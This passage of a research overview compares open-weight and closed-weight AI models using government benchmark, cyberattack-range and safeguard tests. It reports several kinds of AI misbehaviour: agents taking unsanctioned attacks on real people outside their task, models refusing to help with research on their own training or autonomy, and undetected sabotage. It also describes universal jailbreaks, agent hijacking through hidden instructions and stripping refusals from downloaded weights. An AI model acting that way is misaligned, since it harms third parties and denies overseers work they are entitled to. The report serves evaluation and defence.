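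DeepSeek's own figures give a similar impression. In its technical report, DeepSeek (2026) compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on eight of the 21 benchmarks with scores for both models, and many of its losses were small. On GPQA, for example, it scored 90.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 91.3%. The report had no results for PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 or CTF-Archive.

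CAISI wrote that DeepSeek's data made V4 Pro about as capable as models released two months earlier. But DeepSeek itself wrote that V4 Pro fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning, which suggested a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months". The disagreement is therefore between DeepSeek's three to six months and CAISI's eight.

#### Why did V4 Pro do worse on the held-out tests?

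One possible reason is that V4 Pro had seen public questions, or very similar ones, during training. Models can also look up solutions to public tests online. When NIST checked how models had solved the 40 public Cybench puzzles, it found that GPT-5 had done this in three cases and o3 in one. It found no cases for DeepSeek's R1 models. Private tests therefore protect against inflated scores for American models as well as Chinese ones.

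But the results don't prove that V4 Pro had learned the public answers. CTF-Archive is a public benchmark, and V4 Pro did badly on that too. The three maths contests couldn't have shown much of a gap, because all four models scored at least 90%. V4 Pro may instead be weaker at long or unfamiliar tasks, which make up most of CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Either way, a company that wants a model to rewrite its old software has reason to pay more attention to PortBench than to a maths contest.

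Differences in test set-up may also have affected the estimated lag. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6. CAISI measured 74% for V4 Pro, almost 7 points lower, and 79% for Opus 4.6, only about 2 points lower. CAISI put its lower scores down to likely differences in set-up, as it had with V3.1. These may have reduced V4 Pro's score more than Opus 4.6's, which would make the lag look slightly longer than it was.

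### Cost

CAISI also compared V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. It excluded American models that did much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token, and GPT-5.4 mini was the only one left. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks compared, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

Part of the reason for this wide range may be how the two companies set their prices, in dollars per million tokens:

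| | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 1.74 | 0.75 |
| Repeated input | 0.0145 | 0.075 |
| Output | 3.48 | 4.50 |

An agent resends much of the same text to the model at every step, and DeepSeek charges very little for repeated text. A repair job with 100,000 tokens of new input, 2 million of repeated input and 50,000 of output would cost about 38 cents with V4 Pro and 45 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. But a 1,000-token answer to a new 10,000-token document would cost 2.1 cents with V4 Pro and 1.2 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. These examples assume that both models use the same number of tokens, which they often don't.

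CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, which is fair for those tasks but leaves out what buyers spend on failed attempts. CAISI also excluded PortBench, because its cost method couldn't yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2, because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run. The result is still good evidence that V4 Pro was cheap for its ability, but it doesn't show whether V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5, which CAISI considered equally capable.

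### GLM-5.2 two months later

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and found that its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was about six months behind.

Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. As with V4 Pro, the model did worse than claimed on a held-out test. It scored 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% that CAISI had measured for the older Opus 4.6.

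GLM-5.2 was barely better than V4 Pro on most of the tests they shared, so the fall in the estimated lag from eight months to six in one spring is weak evidence that Chinese developers were catching up. GLM-5.2 scored 2 points lower on PortBench and was within about 2 points of V4 Pro on the six public science, maths and bug-fixing benchmarks. Its clearest gain was on CTF-Archive, where it scored 39% and V4 Pro scored 32%.

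CAISI had also changed the tests. The July report has no abstract reasoning domain, so it leaves out ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro had one of its worst results. It adds ExploitBench, a hacking test for which V4 Pro has no score. To find out how much the lag had changed, CAISI would need to recalculate both figures with the same benchmarks.

### Can anyone check a private test?

Outsiders can't rerun PortBench or check it for faulty tasks. In May CAISI said it would publish a detailed description later, but a description wouldn't let DeepSeek confirm its 44% score. This matters because PortBench is one of the few tests with a large gap, and CAISI, which built it, also has the job of promoting American AI.

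CAISI's main reply to the suspicion of bias is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than selecting them by their results. That would rule out testing V4 Pro on thirty benchmarks and publishing the nine least flattering. But it wouldn't rule out choosing benchmarks that suit American models from the start, and readers have to take CAISI's word that it made the commitment. CAISI could remove most of this doubt by publishing the list of benchmarks and their weights before the next Chinese model comes out.

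Other details make a serious error less likely. CAISI ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its installation by reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score. On each benchmark, it used the same agent scaffold and token budgets for every model. The ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, wrote the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and V4 Pro did badly on those too.

Private tests can also leak. The ARC Prize Foundation calls its puzzles "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen them. In July CAISI said it had tested American models through cloud services but had run Chinese ones on its own servers. If it did the same with PortBench in April, the tasks passed through other companies' computers only when it tested the American models. There is no evidence that anyone trained on them, but a private test is least likely to have leaked when it is new.

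### How much does the weighting matter?

CAISI gave equal weight to five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It also gave equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. This stops the three similar maths contests from counting three times as much as the abstract puzzles.

It also gives a lot of weight to the tests on which V4 Pro was weakest. If only the nine benchmarks in the table counted, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive would each carry a fifth of the total weight and PortBench a tenth, so these three would make up half of the result.

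The effect is easy to see with simple averages, which are cruder than CAISI's method:

| | Equal weight per benchmark | Equal weight per domain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 83.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.9% | 70.7% |
| V4 Pro | 72.1% | 63.1% |
| V4 Pro's gap to Opus 4.6 | 4.8 points | 7.7 points |

V4 Pro is behind both American models with either set of weights, but the size of the gap changes. Each choice favours some uses over others. A tutoring company might reasonably give most of the weight to maths and science, where V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6, while a software company would care much more about PortBench. CAISI's equal weights are a sensible default for a government that wants an overall picture, but CAISI should also publish a lag for each domain, as it later did for hacking by matching GLM-5.2 to an earlier American model.

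### Does one scale fit every ability?

The formula gives each model a single ability score, so a model with more points should do at least as well on every benchmark, apart from chance. Opus 4.6 had 199 points more than V4 Pro, yet it scored lower on all three maths contests and on FrontierScience. The differences are small and the contests are short (OTIS-AIME has 30 problems), but the pattern suggests that DeepSeek's model is relatively good at maths. The eight-month lag is therefore an average of a short lag in some subjects and a longer one in others.

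One scale may not be enough to describe how models differ. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), co-written by a researcher at AISI, applied IRT to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Explaining most of the differences between models took three separate factors: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are and how they handle harm that depends on context. Abilities such as maths and programming may be more closely correlated than these factors, so the finding raises a possible problem with CAISI's method but doesn't establish one.

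CAISI chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well. But it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well, and badly written tasks do this less well than others. Epoch's index adds a second number for each benchmark to allow for such differences.

CAISI also had few test-takers, with 35 models and many hundreds of tasks, whereas a school exam may have thousands of students and fifty questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues simulated 18,000 sets of conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) and found that some common ways of fitting IRT can give unreliable rankings when there are few models or when the models' abilities are unevenly spread. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), they also warned that 30 models are too few to estimate the properties of individual tasks well.

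This problem probably affects the estimates of task difficulty more than the models' overall scores, because CAISI estimates a task's difficulty from at most 35 results but a model's ability from hundreds. The one-parameter version also needs less data than more complicated ones. Jiang and colleagues recommend generating artificial results from the fitted formula, fitting the formula to them, and checking whether the original values come back. CAISI could run this check and publish the results.

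### Why do public leaderboards show a smaller gap?

Leaderboards often measure something different. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the leaderboard Arena in front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Kimi K3 also ranked above Opus 4.8 for text. Arena asks users to vote for the better of two answers, so a model can win votes with attractive web pages and still fail at hacking puzzles or abstract reasoning.

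Kimi K3 is a good example of how much the choice of index matters. Scaling01 compared two of them:

| Index | Lag behind the nearest American models | Lag behind the American trend line |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch, preliminary estimate | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

Scaling01 says that agent tasks and short coding problems make up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index, and considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness. Epoch's index covers harder mathematics, where Kimi K3 was weaker. Scaling01 had to calculate Kimi K3's Epoch score from early results, so those figures are less certain.

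Some measures can't be turned into months. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. A reader who doesn't know how fast the scores were rising can't tell whether that gap is two weeks of progress or a year.

CAISI's estimate of eight months is in line with other long-term estimates. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Before CAISI published its result, Chris McGuire also wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) that V4 Pro was broadly consistent with a seven-month American lead. Epoch's four-month estimate for 2026 measures a different gap, the one between open-weight and closed-weight models from any country.

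All these figures depend on what companies have released. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected users, and CAISI's May table doesn't include it. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the lag between the laboratories is longer than the lag between their products. For a business choosing a model, the lag between products matters more, and scores on tasks like its own are a better guide than the number of months.

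## How capable are downloadable models in government cyberattack tests?

By late 2026, the best downloadable models could sometimes complete an attack on a small simulated company network without human help. In tests by AISI and CAISI, leading open-weight models mostly performed about as well as the best closed-weight models of four to seven months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match the leading closed-weight models of June 2026 in AISI's tests, but it failed against a network with no known weaknesses.

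### Skill tasks and cyber ranges

AISI measures hacking ability with skill tasks and cyber ranges. A skill task covers a single job, such as finding the flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model attempts a complete attack, and most steps depend on earlier ones.

A model can do well on skill tasks and still fail on a range, because small error rates compound over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has a 95% chance of getting each one right (an invented figure). If it can't retry, it will complete the attack only 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 98% per step, it will succeed 52% of the time. Real models can retry, but a slightly more reliable model may still get much further on a range.

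Skill tasks don't require this planning and persistence. Ranges do, but they leave out the people and software that would try to stop a real attack. AISI's ranges also don't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% risk of raising an alarm, an attacker would have an 81% chance of raising at least one. A careful security team might then stop an attack that would have succeeded on the range.

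The designers of most ranges also plant a route to the target, so the model is searching for one that exists. Tests on a range therefore show what a model can do to a weakly defended network, but they are much less informative about a network that security staff monitor around the clock, such as a bank's.

### AISI's July 2026 study

In July 2026, AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models were behind in hacking. It used 70 skill tasks and gave each model five attempts at each, with a token budget of 2.5 million per attempt. AISI sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need:

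| Level | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were the best models four months earlier. AISI found similar performance at all four difficulty levels, though there were only eight expert tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

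The range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

GLM-5.2 did worse on this long task than on the skill tasks. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing over such a long task.

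AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But V4 Pro's lag on the range was more than seven months, because it scored below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models even when it was new. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than skill tasks.

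The narrowing since 2025 is also less certain than it looks. The two estimates overlap at six and seven months, and the newer one is based on only two open-weight models. For GLM-5.2, CAISI's tests support the lower end of the newer estimate. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older. It put GLM-5.2's overall lag at about six months, so the model was relatively good at hacking for its general ability.

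### The cost of an attack

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. These are AISI's estimates in dollars, based on the developers' advertised prices:

| Model | Full run on the range | Skill task, compared with a similar model |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 85 | 15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46 | 6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | 85 | 12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.19 | 0.28 |

An attacker could buy about 71 range runs with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra runs would be a serious advantage if V4 Pro fails mainly through bad luck, since one success in 71 might be enough, but they won't help if it lacks a skill the attack requires.

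Like CAISI's cost comparison, the task prices leave out failures. They cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so easy tasks are probably overrepresented. AISI also ran the open-weight models through other providers, whose prices may differ.

Refusals hardly affected the tests. V4 Pro occasionally refused a skill task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but agreed after a few retries. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten tasks testing whether models would help build working attacks, although it refused most openly malicious requests.

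### Kimi K3 and its wide margin of error

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 that month on ExploitBench, a public benchmark covering 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The score counts the milestones the model reaches, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses.

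Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the unnamed American models. According to NIST, Kimi K3 did not reach the final milestone for any of the 41 flaws, while the American models reached it for 20 on average. Kimi K3's score is therefore not the share of targets it could take over.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten runs, so the other nine must have averaged about step 15. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

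One success in ten runs is a very rough measure of reliability. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten runs 35% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% would succeed at most once 15% of the time. In May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had completed the same attack in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two. Ten runs are too few to prove that either was more reliable than Kimi K3. The best closed-weight models had improved by July, when two of them completed six and seven of ten runs.

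Mythos Preview, released in April, was the first model to complete the attack. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released only three months later, also completed it. Kimi K3 was further behind by other measures, including ExploitBench, where it scored lower than Opus 4.8 had in CAISI's testing.

The institutes also estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on CAISI's usual points scale, using a method based on item response theory (IRT). The margin of error was wider than for other models because this estimate relied on ExploitBench alone, while the others were based on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. Kimi K3's hosting set-up had limited the institutes to a small selection of tests.

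The uncertainty is probably wider than the published margin, because all 41 tasks concern one piece of software, and a model can be weak at attacking browsers but good at moving through a company network. Kimi K3 may be an example. It closed about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American group on the range, but only about 15% on ExploitBench. The comparison is crude because the steps differ in difficulty, but it suggests that ExploitBench alone may understate the model's ability.

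The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain the low ExploitBench score. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would contain little about advanced hacking. A model trained on them could do well on ordinary benchmarks without learning to build advanced attacks. This explanation fits the scores, but the tests can't show how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

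### GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested.

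Government testers also found a large improvement. In an assessment published on 17 September 2026, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own results on 30 October, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code.

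In tests by the private security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 lags behind closed-weight models depend on what the testers compare. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had strong abilities to build complete attacks on its own. GLM-5.3 came out in August, four months after Mythos Preview. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and found a lag of six to seven months, which would put GLM-5.3 level with closed-weight models from before Mythos Preview. Both findings can be true if GLM-5.3 is better at building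 attacks than at the other skills in the index. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed-weight models, so independent results should count for more than its own on this question.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro against better-defended networks

The Last Ones had become too easy to show differences between the best models, so results from harder networks are more useful. On 8 December 2026, AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, which compares the two models on three new ranges. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. Anthropic's Mythos 5 dates from June.

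Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results for each range:

| Range | Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Small company network with antivirus on every machine; the model starts inside | 3 of 10 attacks completed; step 20 of 23 on average | 2 of 10 completed; step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | Patched machines; the model starts outside without a password | 1 of 10 completed | None completed; step 21 of 23 at best |
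| Zero Energy | No planted route and no known weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

These figures don't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better than Mythos 5. A model with a true success rate of 50% would complete three or fewer of ten attacks about 17% of the time, so the true success rates could differ a lot in either direction. AISI concludes that the two models are comparable, though it can't rule out modest differences.

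The Doing Life result is more worrying than Kimi K3's single success in July, because its network follows basic security advice and runs antivirus software. But the network has no human defenders, no response to an attack in progress and no cloud services. Zero Energy is the most reassuring of the three for well-run organisations, since both models failed every time. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved it in every run they completed.

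Each successful Kimi run on Doing Life Advanced cost about $42. An attacker would also pay for failed runs. If those cost the same, one success in ten attempts would cost about $420, which is still very little for a break-in.

AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it to customers, and didn't need a jailbreak because the model refused nothing. It ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off. The comparison is a fair measure of ability, but Kimi K3.1 Pro may be more useful to a criminal because the public version of Mythos 5 has those safeguards on.

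AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held, because Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. The lag would be longer, at about six months, if the earlier Mythos Preview would have done equally well on the new ranges. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in hacking.

#### Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from training

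Moonshot had tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking by removing data about cyberattacks from its training text and practice environments, while keeping its general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%.

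The filtered version failed 19% of the test, compared with 9.5% without filtering, but it still succeeded on most of it. This is plausible because much of an attack is ordinary technical work, such as reading unfamiliar code, running commands and recovering from errors. A model can have these skills even if it was trained on little material about hacking.

AISI's result shows that filtering Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data wasn't enough to keep the model below the level of the best closed-weight models of June. It doesn't prove that the filtering failed, because AISI compared the model with Mythos 5 and not with an unfiltered Kimi, which might have completed more attacks. AISI's three ranges also didn't test the development of new exploits, where missing training data might matter more.

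Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model that only matches what closed-weight models could do months earlier meets that aim, but it can still be more dangerous than they were because nobody can monitor or recall the downloaded copies.

### Does the lag give defenders time to prepare?

AISI's July study argues that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. The best closed-weight models arrive first, with safeguards against misuse, so defenders can use them to find and fix weaknesses before criminals can download an equally capable model without those safeguards.

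Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview is the clearest example. The company first gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which is good evidence that defenders can use a head start. But after a flaw is found, the supplier must still write a patch and every customer must install it.

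A few months' difference in the lag between a closed-weight model and an equally capable open-weight one can decide whether defenders finish patching in time. Suppose they find a flaw in a hospital's booking system on the day the closed-weight model comes out. The supplier takes two months to release a patch, and the hospital takes another three to test and install it (both figures are invented). If the lag is seven months, the hospital finishes two months before the open-weight model arrives. If it is four and a half months, the hospital is exposed for two weeks.

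A patch can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. ExploitBench gives models both the patch and the flawed software for this reason, and an attacker can get both once the supplier publishes the fix. Installing patches slowly therefore becomes more dangerous as open-weight models improve. A hospital using a system its supplier no longer maintains gains almost nothing from the lag, because it may never get a patch.

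The argument also holds only if criminals can't get the same help from closed-weight models. If they can get past the safeguards or steal the weights, the preparation period ends early. This is a serious concern because AISI had earlier found that it could break the safeguards of every system it had tested, although some attacks took specialists many hours. Limiting a model to trusted defenders reduces the risk, but another company may soon release a similar one more widely. Axios reported that only a month after Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting flaws, and that defenders' head start was shrinking faster than expected.

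The lag could also shrink suddenly. AISI warned in July that it couldn't use its estimate to predict whether open-weight developers would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that at least one developer did, after roughly the usual delay. A developer that made such a jump independently could release its model without any delay.

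Open-weight models help defenders as well as attackers. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models' safeguards blocked its requests. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. A small organisation without access to a restricted programme like Glasswing can run an open-weight model on its own machines.

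The danger from open-weight models can grow even if their lag behind closed-weight models stays the same, because each new open-weight model matches a stronger closed-weight model than the last one did. According to Faisal, AISI expects that during 2027 open-weight models will gain the abilities of the best closed-weight models of December 2026. These include GPT-6 Astra, which can break into the Zero Energy network, where both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed. AISI repeats the National Cyber Security Centre's advice to invest in basic protections now. These would help against today's downloadable models, but GPT-6 Astra got into Zero Energy even though it was well secured, so organisations will also need people or software that can detect and stop an attack.

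## Do the safeguards of released models hold, and do the models stay within their instructions?

By December 2025, AISI had found a general way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its experts needed more than seven hours to do this for one system, but only ten minutes for another released six months earlier. In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than other open-weight models but answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. AISI also tested how models behave when nobody asks them to do harm. Four models never sabotaged safety research in simulations, but GPT-6 Astra, tested before its release, often attacked simulated targets outside its task.

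### From ten minutes to seven hours

A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. AISI reported in the Trends Report that it had found one for every system it tested. The answers these jailbreaks produced were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The evidence that safeguards are improving comes mainly from two leading systems, "Model A" and "Model B", released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. AISI's experts tried to get both to answer requests about biological misuse. This took 10 minutes with Model A, using a weakness that was already public, and over 7 hours with Model B, for which they had to develop a new attack. Model B took about 40 times as long, but both attacks worked about equally well once the experts had them.

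AISI doesn't say whether the same company made both systems, or whether it tested the versions that customers used. It also gives only one timing for each system, and another team might have been quicker or slower. The UK government described the result as an increase "between model generations", which suggests a broader trend than two systems can establish.

Biological misuse is also one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies said that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed-weight ones, according to a summary of the talk.

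More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, the advanced science test, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Differences in GPQA score explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the most important factor was how much work a company had put into its defences, such as extra safety training and real-time monitoring.

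AISI's later work suggests that even the strongest safeguards can still be broken. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, the number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak becomes a less useful measure of safety. Digital Today reported that when AISI tested GPT-5.5 that spring, its team found a way past the safeguards in about six hours and got dangerous answers to every malicious prompt it had prepared.

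### Could attackers hijack GLM-5.2?

CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model's release, and published the assessment on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). It tested agent hijacking with HijackEval, a private benchmark it had built. In the test, the model works as an office agent with simulated emails, calendar events and documents, some of which contain hidden instructions from an attacker.

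CAISI first tried 31 publicly available attacks, with four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. For each model and each combination of task and hiding place, it chose the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and tested it on another. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. This is a good result, but developers can train a model to resist attacks that are already public.

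A harder test used software that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed-weight ones. This evidence is more limited because CAISI used only one malicious task, hidden in one place, and repeated the search five times. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. It had used a different benchmark for DeepSeek in 2025, so the two evaluations can't show how much open-weight models had improved.

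CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on and the open-weight models without any filters, so the results don't show which developer trained its model better. Filters also complicated the comparison with American models in the DeepSeek evaluation.

### What did GLM-5.2 refuse?

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests about hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step, probably because these tasks had no openly malicious purpose. Security researchers do the same work to show that a flaw is serious, so a model that always refused it would be less useful to them.

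On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often and gave more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but it complied less often than the other Chinese models.

CAISI's biology test measured compliance, which is whether the model did what the user asked, and detail, which is how much relevant material the answer contained. CAISI estimated detail by looking for keywords specific to each question. The test didn't measure whether the answers were correct.

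A harmless question shows why these are separate measurements. Suppose a tester asks how to replace a bicycle's brake cable and has a list of ten terms that a full answer should include. The model might respond in any of these ways (all invented):

| Answer | Complies? | Terms included | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines, but names some parts while explaining why | No | 3 of 10 | Yes, as far as it goes |
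| Agrees, then gives only general encouragement | Yes | 0 of 10 | Nothing to check |
| Names every part but puts the steps in the wrong order | Yes | 10 of 10 | No |
| Gives a short method that works | Yes | 5 of 10 | Yes |

A test of compliance alone would give the last three answers the same score, and a keyword count would rank the wrong method above the one that works. CAISI's two measures gave different results for GLM-5.2 because jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

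In its comparison of Models A and B, AISI warned that a model's compliance with a request doesn't show whether the information it gives is accurate or whether a novice could follow it. Answering those questions requires an uplift study.

### Why prompt tests set only a lower bound for open weights

CAISI tried to get around GLM-5.2's refusals only by changing the prompt. But someone who has downloaded the weights can alter the model to remove its refusals, which AISI says is cheap and needs only basic techniques. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

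Suppose a model answers 5% of harmful requests under the best available jailbreak, and an altered copy answers 90% (both figures are invented). A test that uses only prompts would measure 5%, which is correct for people who use the model as published but far too low for a criminal willing to alter it.

The score for a closed-weight model is also a lower bound, since someone may find a better jailbreak. But an ordinary customer can't alter the weights and has to get past the developer's filters while risking a ban, so the same 5% is more reassuring for a closed-weight model. For an open-weight model, capability tests are a better guide to what a determined criminal could get from it.

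This problem matters much less for hijacking, because the attacker doesn't control the victim's copy. If an accounting firm uses GLM-5.2 to sort invoices, a criminal who sends the firm a malicious invoice can't change its model, but can download the same model and practise on it in private.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that further training by users might undo it.

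### Would a model misbehave without being asked?

Safeguard tests measure what people can get a model to do. AISI also runs alignment tests, which look at whether a model follows its intended goals when it has a chance not to. Several of them mixed public models with unreleased ones:

| Test | Already public | Tested before release |
|---|---|---|
| Research sabotage, first round | Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 |
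| Research sabotage, second round | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 |
| Attacks outside the task | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* (November 2025) gives the first-round results for the Anthropic models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account and adds GPT-5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and got a task such as producing training data or choosing a monitor for another model. A separate language model wrote the users' messages and made up the results of the assistant's actions.

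In many scenarios, the research would make a model less independent or change its values. The testers also varied whether the assistant was itself the model under study and whether it worked alone. The assistant could sabotage the research by quietly doing a bad job.

None of the four models sabotaged safety research, as far as AISI could tell. An automated grader flagged some attempts, but people checked a sample and found only false alarms. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, particularly with research that would reduce a model's autonomy or contribute to their own training. Refusals can delay safety research, but they are much less dangerous than sabotage because researchers can see them.

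The result is encouraging, but a model that sabotaged research only when it predicted it would not be caught would also have passed, and one that recognised the test might have too. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5 than for the Anthropic models because AISI could not read GPT-5's full reasoning. AISI expanded the tests for the second round.

### GPT-6 Astra and attacks outside the task

Incidents in July 2026 prompted AISI's next test. Agents in one of its hacking tests took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and noted that it had given the agents open internet access and switched off filters that customers normally face.

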